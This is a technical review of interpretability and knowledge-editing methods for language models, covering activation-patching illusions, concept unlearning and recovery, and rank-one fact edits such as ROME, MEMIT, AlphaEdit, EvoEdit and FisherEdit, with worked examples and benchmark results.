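An intervention can change the output as intended without changing anything the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for *activation patching*, in which researchers run a network on one input and replace part of its activity with activity recorded on another. For example, if researchers patch in activity from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", the patched part seems to hold the location.

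To patch along a single direction v of length 1, from input A into input B, one changes the activity h_B to

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

An example with two neurons shows how this can mislead. Neuron 1 distinguishes the inputs, with activity 1 for A and −1 for B, but no later layer uses it. The output equals neuron 2's activity, which is 0 for both inputs.

Suppose we now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, an equal mixture of the two neurons' axes. The dot product with v is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so the patch adds √2·v = (1, 1) to B's activity of (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. The difference between the inputs comes from neuron 1, and the influence on the output comes from neuron 2. The patch carries information from neuron 1 to neuron 2, which the network itself never does.

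Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem for patching, but the same arithmetic applies to ablation. Removing v from A's activity of (1, 0) leaves (½, −½), so the output changes from 0 to −½. Neuron 1 in the running example is also a mixed direction, from the point of view of the readout for b. Its axis is

(1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)

The readout for b responds only to activity along (1, −1). When only a is present, all the activity is along (1, 1), but setting neuron 1 to zero turns some of it into activity along (1, −1). An ablation aimed at a therefore produced a false reading for b.

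Feed-forward blocks leave a lot of room for such mixtures. A block often has four times as many neurons as its output vector has entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neurons' activity have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences in which a model has to work out which of two people received something. They searched one feed-forward block and found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this block contributed almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect with stored facts, which matters for methods that rewrite those facts.

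Alternatively, the block might really contain two representations of the names' positions whose effects normally cancel, and patching one of them would reveal it. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely as a general explanation, because their results suggest that such a direction exists in nearly every feed-forward block between two parts of a model that exchange a feature.

Removing from v the part that later layers ignore, then patching again, can expose the two-neuron illusion. The removal leaves (0, 1), along which A and B have the same activity, so the patch has no effect. If the network used v to distinguish the inputs, they would still differ along the remaining direction. Makelov and colleagues also studied the running vector to which the layers add their outputs. They found a direction in it for the names' positions, and further experiments supported the view that the model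 used this direction. They argue that patches to the running vector are less prone to the illusion.

Ablation can also miss a part that the network uses. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that when they ablated one part of a language model, other parts that are normally inactive took over. The output may then change little, even though the network was using the ablated part before.

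### Erasing a concept from a readable network

It is hard to check whether any trace of a deleted concept remains in a language model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses networks small enough for researchers to look for the concept in the weights.

They trained two-layer networks to detect whether any of several groups of inputs was fully active. A typical network had 16 inputs in four groups of four, and each group counted as one concept. As in the networks Adler and colleagues studied, neurons with positive output weights detected the groups, sometimes more than one group per neuron, and neurons with negative output weights suppressed false alarms.

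Kodama and colleagues tried to erase one or two concepts with each of three methods:

- *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to increase the error on examples of the target.
- The *task vector* method first trains the network further on the target, and then moves the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction.
- *Distillation* trains a new network, from random starting weights, to imitate the old one on data without the target.

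The researchers tuned each method until the network no longer detected the target at all but still recognised the other concepts. They then retrained the network for up to 60 rounds and recorded how many rounds it took to detect at least 80% of the target's examples. The table gives the median number of rounds for networks whose concepts shared no inputs.

| Erasure method | Retrained on the target | Retrained on all concepts | Retrained on other concepts only |
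| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of networks didn't recover) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% didn't recover) |
| Distillation | 17 | none recovered | none recovered |

After gradient ascent or the task vector method, many networks regained the concept without being shown any examples of it. This may be because erasure barely changed the direction of the weights that encoded the target. For these two methods, the average cosine distance between those weights before and after erasure was between 0.000 and 0.017, where 0 means identical directions and 1 means orthogonal ones.

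Such a small change can silence a concept because the neuron has a threshold. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from each of the target concept's four inputs and a bias of −3.5. With all four inputs active, it outputs 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. Reducing every weight to 0.85 gives 3.4 − 3.5, which is negative, so the neuron no longer responds. The weights still point in the same direction, so their cosine distance from the originals is 0. If training on another concept that shares this neuron then raises its bias to −3.3, the neuron responds to the target again, with an output of 0.1.

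Distillation gave a distance of about 1. Part of this may come from the order of the neurons, since a new network could have the same detector in a different place and look completely different when corresponding neurons are compared. The recovery results are better evidence that the target's encoding was gone. Training on all the concepts did not bring the target back within the 60 rounds tested, though longer training might have. Training on the target alone brought it back in 17 rounds, so the network could still learn it after distillation.

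Kodama and colleagues also asked whether the other two methods allowed recovery because any small disturbance could undo the erasure, or because retraining specifically reversed it. For each neuron and concept, they calculated how much of the change during retraining lay along the same line as the change during erasure. After erasure with a task vector, the average share was between 0.91 and 1.00. They conclude that random drift doesn't explain the recovery well, because random changes would give about 0.4 for a concept with four inputs and less for concepts with more inputs.

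Symmetry may explain part of that result. The inputs that make up a concept play the same role, so training may raise or lower all their weights by similar amounts. Erasure and retraining would then change the weights along the same line even if retraining did not tend to restore what erasure removed.

Networks whose concepts shared inputs further support the researchers' explanation. When Kodama and colleagues retrained these networks only on other concepts, every network erased with a task vector recovered the target, in a median of 6 rounds instead of 14. After gradient ascent, the share that failed to recover fell from 54% to 17%. With shared inputs, training on the remaining concepts could strengthen more of the weights that the erased concept also needed.

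## Changing one stored fact

Updating a fact in a language model, such as who holds an office, requires replacing one stored association without changing the others. If the fact is stored as a key-value pair in a weight matrix W, the edit has to make the key kₑ return a new value vₑ while every other key still returns its old value.

### The rank-one edit

Let δ = vₑ − Wkₑ be the change that the edit has to make to the output. If kₑ has length 1, it is enough to add the outer product of δ and kₑ:

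W′ = W + δkₑᵀ

For the edited key, kₑ·kₑ = 1, so the output becomes Wkₑ + δ = vₑ. For any other key k,

W′k = Wk + (kₑ·k)δ

The edit therefore moves the output for any other key k in the same direction as the edited output, by a fraction that depends on how much the two keys overlap. If k also has length 1, that fraction is the cosine of the angle between the keys. The output for an orthogonal key doesn't change, and the output for a key with a cosine of 0.05 moves 5% as far as the edited one.

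The two-neuron memory from earlier sections has the rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). It returns (1, 1) for pattern a and (1, −1) for pattern b. Changing the value for a to (3, 1) requires δ = (2, 0), so the edit adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the first row and nothing to the second. With the new rows (2, 1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1), the memory returns (3, 1) for a and still returns (1, −1) for b. The edit changes all four weights of neuron 1, which help to store both patterns, but the changes cancel for b. Switching neuron 1 off, by contrast, disturbed both patterns.

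The input (1, 0, 0, 0) overlaps a by ½. Its output moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0), which is half of δ.

#### Protecting the most common directions

Keys in a real network use some directions much more than others, so an edit does less damage if it avoids those directions. Let C be the sum of kkᵀ over a large sample of ordinary keys, known as their second-moment matrix. If one row of W changes by d, the squared disturbances to that row's outputs add up to dᵀCd over the sample. The row must also satisfy d·kₑ = δⱼ, where δⱼ is the change that its own output needs. At the minimum, Cd is a multiple of kₑ, so d is a multiple of C⁻¹kₑ. Scaling d to give the required change, and doing the same for every row, gives

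W′ = W + δ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The added matrix is still a single outer product, which is why this is a *rank-one* edit. Another key now receives the following share of δ:

p(kₑ, k) = kₑᵀC⁻¹k / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

Compared with the plain edit, the version with C disturbs keys in common directions less and keys in rare directions more. For example, suppose C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ordinary keys mostly lie along the first axis, and let kₑ = (0.6, 0.8). The plain edit disturbs the key (1, 0) by 60% of δ, while the version with C disturbs it by only 10%. For the key (0, 1), the disturbance rises from 80% to 118%.

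### How repeated edits add up

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extend the formula from one edit to a sequence. After n edits, the output for an unrelated key k has moved by

p(k₁, k)δ₁ + p(k₂, k)δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, k)δₙ

Suppose that each δ has length 1 and each share is 0.05. If the changes point in random directions, their squared lengths add up, so 1,000 edits move the output for an unrelated fact by 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6 times as far as an edit aimed at that fact would. If the changes all point the same way, they move it 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 times as far. Matching the effect of one direct edit takes 400 edits in random directions but only 20 in the same direction.

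Hu and colleagues write that the interference accumulates linearly, but it does so only when the changes are aligned. Random keys in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by 0.01, so 1,000 random edits would move an unrelated output by only about 0.3. Severe damage after a few hundred edits therefore requires larger overlaps, aligned changes or edits that get bigger.

Edits can get bigger because each δ depends on the matrix left by earlier edits. If those edits have pushed the output for the next key far from its original value, the next edit must be larger to reach its target, and a larger edit causes larger side effects.

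Earlier edits also degrade more than later ones. When 1,000 facts are edited one after another, the first is exposed to side effects from the other 999 edits, and the last to none.

### ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues introduced this way of editing language models in 2022 with ROME, short for "Rank-One Model Editing". ROME treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward block as the memory. The key is the activity of the block's neurons at the last token of the subject, such as "Darrieux" in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux". ROME finds the new value by gradient descent, adjusting the block's output until the model gives the desired answer.

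MEMIT, from the same group in the same year, changes many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys to edit, those of V₁ their new values, and those of K₀ a sample of ordinary keys. MEMIT chooses the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures how far the edits miss their targets, and the second how much they disturb ordinary keys. For a single edit, the solution is ROME's formula with λ added to the denominator, so MEMIT makes slightly less than the full change. If kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ = 1 and λ = 0.25, it makes 80% of the change, with 80% of the side effects.

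#### How well they work now

Most tests use CounterFact, a set of false facts for a model to learn, and report three scores. *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. *Generalisation* is the same share for paraphrased questions. *Specificity* is the share of questions about neighbouring facts for which the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer. Each score compares only two answers, so a model that had lost all relevant knowledge could score about 50% by chance.

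ROME is still effective for isolated edits. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, measured an efficacy of 100% and a generalisation of 98.9% on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. But specificity fell from 85.9% in the unedited model to 77.3% with ROME and 80.9% with MEMIT.

Both methods fail after long sequences of edits. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, made about 1,000 edits to a Llama 3 model in batches of 100, without resetting it between batches. MEMIT ended with scores of 48.0%, 47.6% and 52.5%, about what guessing would give. ROME's efficacy was 33.8%, so the model preferred the old answer for most of the edited facts. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, edited Llama 3 one fact at a time. Its performance on general language tasks collapsed within about 400 edits with ROME and 800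 with MEMIT.

Later methods mostly keep the same keys, values and matrix and change only how they limit side effects, so ROME and MEMIT are now used mainly as foundations and baselines.

### Do overlapping keys explain the damage?

Hu and colleagues measured p in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, with up to 13 billion parameters. They took 128 facts that every model could complete correctly, recorded the key for each subject in every layer, and estimated C from Wikipedia text. In every layer of every model, p was nonzero for some pairs of different facts, which means that editing one fact could affect another. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large.

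The largest values in the first layer seem to come from shared spelling. In GPT-J, seven pairs of facts had p = 1.00 in both directions, and the next highest value was 0.13. The seven included Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, and "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". The subjects in each pair end with the same letters or digits, and probably with the same token. GPT-J's first feed-forward block receives only the embedding of the current token, so subjects with the same last token have identical keys there. Hu and colleagues conclude that such pairs are closely related in meaning, but "Final Fantasy X" and "Honda CBX", which are among the next highest pairs, have little in common except their final letter.

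An edit in that layer would affect both members of such a pair equally. But editors usually change later layers, where the keys also reflect the preceding words. Yang and colleagues, for example, edit layers 4 to 8.

Hu and colleagues also report that larger models have less overlap. They measure this with kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close to the average and a few lie far from it. Kurtosis depends on a distribution's shape, not its scale, so multiplying every overlap by ten would leave it unchanged. Higher kurtosis alone therefore doesn't mean that edits cause less interference, although the plots for larger models look cleaner.

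Multiplying the keys by C^(−½), called *whitening*, makes ordinary keys vary equally in every direction, and p is proportional to the dot product of two whitened keys. In the last layers of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but the angles between the original keys did not. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models tend to store facts orthogonally. This evidence is weak because whitening brings most pairs of ordinary keys close to a right angle, whatever the model has learned.

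When Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME, its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it could no longer recall them. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. The formula shows that editing a linear memory has no side effects if p is zero for every pair. However, they did not test whether the facts with the largest overlaps were lost first, or how much of the damage came from the edits growing larger. Keys can also overlap without superposition, because two subjects share features.

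#### Which edits fail

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *NAMET*, compared overlaps with the success of individual edits. They used MEMIT to change up to 1,000 facts at once and counted an edit as successful only if the model produced the new answer. (Efficacy is more lenient, since an edited model can find the new answer more likely than the old one and still say something else.)

| Facts edited at once | Accuracy, Llama 2 | Accuracy, DeepSeek |
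| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 90.0% | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | 86.8% | 97.8% |

Dai and colleagues gave each edit an overlap score equivalent to the average squared cosine between its key and the other edited keys. With 1,000 edits, the half with the highest scores accounted for 73% of the failures in Llama 2 and all 22 failures in DeepSeek. If overlap made no difference, that half would account for 50% of the failures.

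The difference was also large when five tokens of other text preceded the question. The ten Llama 2 edits with the lowest overlap then succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 39% for the ten with the highest. This is a correlation in a small sample, but the edits with more overlap failed more often, as the formula predicts. The result covers edits made together, not facts that the editor meant to leave alone.

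### Keeping an edit in the null space

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, tries to remove side effects instead of merely reducing them. It multiplies the update by a matrix P that deletes every direction used by the keys to be preserved. Since PK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the preserved keys give exactly the same outputs as before.

Suppose an editor wants to change the output for the key kₑ = 0.8a + 0.6b while preserving the output for pattern b. A plain edit would move the output for b by 60% of δ. Removing the b component from the key leaves 0.8a. The edit then adds the outer product of δ and 1.25a, which changes the output for kₑ by the full δ, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and leaves the output for b unchanged. As with the pseudoinverse, this vector is longer than the original key, so the edit has a larger side effect on keys with a large component along a. If the key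 were b itself, no edit could both change its output and preserve it.

#### Why the null space is only approximate

AlphaEdit uses about 100,000 pieces of Wikipedia text to estimate which directions to protect. Each feed-forward block in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 14,336 neurons, so its keys have 14,336 dimensions. The keys from the text far outnumber these dimensions, so hardly any direction is exactly orthogonal to all of them.

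AlphaEdit therefore splits the activity space into orthogonal directions and protects only those whose eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is above a threshold, typically 0.01. Each eigenvalue measures how large the sampled keys' components are in that direction. AlphaEdit treats the remaining directions as free. If the eigenvalues are averages over the sample, ordinary keys can have components of up to about 0.1 in a "free" direction, and an edit there will slightly change the outputs for those keys.

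Lowering the threshold protects more directions but leaves fewer for the edit to use. Some of the protected directions may also distinguish the key being edited from other keys. When Yang and colleagues lowered AlphaEdit's threshold on Llama 3, specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply.

Preserving several kinds of knowledge makes the shortage worse. In *MuEdit*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider edits to different domains, such as factual knowledge and safety-related behaviour, each with its own keys to preserve. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two domains could each leave 600 free but have only 200 of them in common, and a third domain could remove those 200 as well. They measure the conflict between two domains as the fraction of the smaller free space that is lost when both are protected, which is two-thirds in this example. They arrange the tasks to keep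 conflicts between neighbouring ones small, and where a conflict is still too large, they stop protecting some directions.

#### Protecting earlier edits

AlphaEdit calculates P once, from the model's original knowledge, so P doesn't protect facts added later. AlphaEdit discourages changes to those facts by penalizing changes to the outputs for previously edited keys.

EvoEdit, the method of Lyu and colleagues, updates P after each batch. It finds the part of the new keys that P still leaves free and removes those directions too:

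P_new = P − QQᵀ

where the columns of Q are orthogonal vectors of length 1 that span that part. Suppose that one edit has changed the value for pattern a, and the next key is (a + c)/√2. A plain edit would move the output for a by 71% of the new δ. EvoEdit has already removed a from P, so it makes the new edit along c, and the output for a stays the same.

Lyu and colleagues prove that, without any cut-off, the updated projector protects every key from the original set and from earlier edits. In practice they ignore directions that the new keys barely use, so the protection is approximate. They compared the methods after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, in batches of 100:

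| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 47.6% | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 58.3% | 51.8% |
| EvoEdit | 98.3% | 91.2% | 63.9% |

In a separate test with 2,000 edits made one at a time, accuracy on the first 100 edited facts fell 53% between the 100th edit and the last with AlphaEdit. With EvoEdit, it fell 2%, or 7% for paraphrased questions.

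Updating the projector clearly helped preserve earlier edits, but it didn't prevent damage to neighbouring facts. EvoEdit's specificity of 63.9% is far below the 85.9% that Zhang and colleagues measured for an unedited Llama 3. Each new key can also take up one more dimension. With 14,336 neurons, 10,000 edits could use more than two-thirds of the available dimensions, and an exact version of the method would eventually run out of free directions.

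### Projection or regularisation?

AlphaEdit also penalises the size of the update by adding λ‖ΔP‖² to the quantity it minimises. This is a form of *regularisation*, which discourages large weight changes in general. In an October 2026 preprint, Yang and colleagues tested whether AlphaEdit's success comes from the projection or from this penalty.

They first examined P, the projector that AlphaEdit uses by default. In the Llama 3 layer they plotted, only a few dozen directions exceeded the threshold, so P left nearly all of the 14,336 dimensions unchanged and was almost an identity matrix. When they switched the projector off and kept the penalty, all three scores stayed nearly the same over most of the range of λ.

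Changing λ could have a much larger effect. At λ = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. At 0.0001, the updates had large but temporary spikes in size, and at 0.001 and above, their size stayed under control. This fits the idea that edits can set off a cycle in which each edit has to correct a larger disturbance than the last.

Once the penalty was strong enough to prevent runaway growth, its exact strength mattered little. Between λ = 0.001 and λ = 1, the average of AlphaEdit's three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama 3, 0.4 on Olmo 3 and 1.6 on Qwen 2.5.

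#### Weighting the penalty by importance

Yang and colleagues' own method, FisherEdit, drops the projector and penalises changes to some weights more than others. For each weight, it estimates an importance Fᵢⱼ, the average squared gradient of the model's error on 1,000 exam questions. This is large if a small change to the weight strongly affects the model's answers. The penalty is

λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ², summed over all the weights

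FisherEdit also keeps AlphaEdit's penalty on changes to earlier edits. After about 1,000 edits to Llama 3, the scores were:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit, λ = 1 | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% |
| AlphaEdit, λ = 0.001 | 99.9% | 90.8% | 75.0% |
| FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| FisherEdit with equal importance for all weights | 99.9% | 91.0% | 72.2% |

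The advantage in specificity was not reliable. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random orders of the edits, FisherEdit averaged 73.9% and AlphaEdit (with λ = 1) 73.8%. FisherEdit's generalisation was higher, at 92.7% compared with 90.2%.

The table also gives some evidence against the claim that the projector does very little. AlphaEdit at λ = 0.001 scored 2.7 points higher on specificity than the version with equal importance, which uses the same λ and seems to differ only in lacking the projector. These are single runs, so the difference could be noise, but it is larger than FisherEdit's lead over the standard AlphaEdit in the same table.

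The ablations show that regularisation is necessary and that AlphaEdit's default projector contributes little to efficacy or generalisation. Other projectors could still help. EvoEdit, which Yang and colleagues did not include in their comparison, protects earlier edits as well as original knowledge. Its largest advantage came after 10,000 edits, ten times as many as Yang and colleagues made. However, Lyu and colleagues did not isolate the projector's effect, because EvoEdit also drops AlphaEdit's penalty on changes to earlier edits.

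### Damage to related facts

An edit may preserve facts about unrelated subjects but damage other facts about the subject it changes. After an edit changes who is president of the United States, for example, the model should still know the country's capital. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 edits to Llama 3. For each edit, they chose one fact with the same subject but a different relation, and one that shared no subject, relation or object with the edit. With all four editing methods they tried, including ROME and AlphaEdit, the facts about the same subject were damaged more.

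The pattern is similar in their larger tests. The first column comes from a new dataset of facts about the edited subjects, and the second gives specificity on CounterFact.

| Llama 3 | Other facts about the same subject | Facts about neighbouring subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before editing | 80.9% | 85.9% |
| ROME | 53.0% | 77.3% |
| MEMIT | 61.5% | 80.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 65.6% | 78.5% |

ROME lost 28 points on the same subject and 9 on neighbouring ones. The two columns use different questions and scores, so the losses aren't strictly comparable, but the direct test with 1,000 edits also showed a larger loss on the same subject.

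Key overlap is a natural explanation. A language model processes text from left to right, and these methods take the key from the last token of the subject. "The University of Washington is based in" and "The University of Washington is located in" are identical up to that token, so their keys are too. Hu and colleagues found p = 1.00 for this pair in all four models whose highest values they list. A question about the university's founder would also have the same key if the subject came first. Editing any of these facts adds all of δ to the block's output for all of them. The model's answers about the other facts stay the same only if δ lies in a direction that doesn't affect how later layers produce those answers.

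This explanation only partly fits the data. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the keys overlap. Many of their questions also put the relation first, as in "The name of the capital city of", so the keys for one subject can differ. The damage also didn't consistently increase when the other relation was closer in meaning to the edited one. For ROME on Llama 3, accuracy fell from 56.8% for the least related facts to 47.8% for the most related, but with MEMIT, accuracy was lowest in the middle group, at 54.9%, compared with 64.6% and 62.6% in the other two.

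Another of their experiments fits the explanation better. When they changed up to eight facts about one subject together, ROME's success rate fell sharply as the number of facts increased. A matrix can return only one output for each key, so edits conflict when they assign different values to nearly the same key.

If the keys can't separate two facts, an editor can still try to separate them through the values. Zhang and colleagues' method, DiKE, trains a small network to split the model's representation of a subject into a part related to the edited fact and a part related to everything else. It then multiplies MEMIT's update by

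(AᵀA + I)⁻¹

where A is the matrix that reads the subject for the unrelated part. If A doubles the length of vectors along some direction, this divides the update's component there by 1 + 2² = 5. Directions that A ignores keep their full change, so the edit can still take effect. On Llama 3, DiKE raised accuracy on other facts about the same subject to 70.6%, from 61.5% with MEMIT, while 99.1% of its edits succeeded. Giving MEMIT extra facts about the subject to preserve raised its accuracy only to 66.3%.
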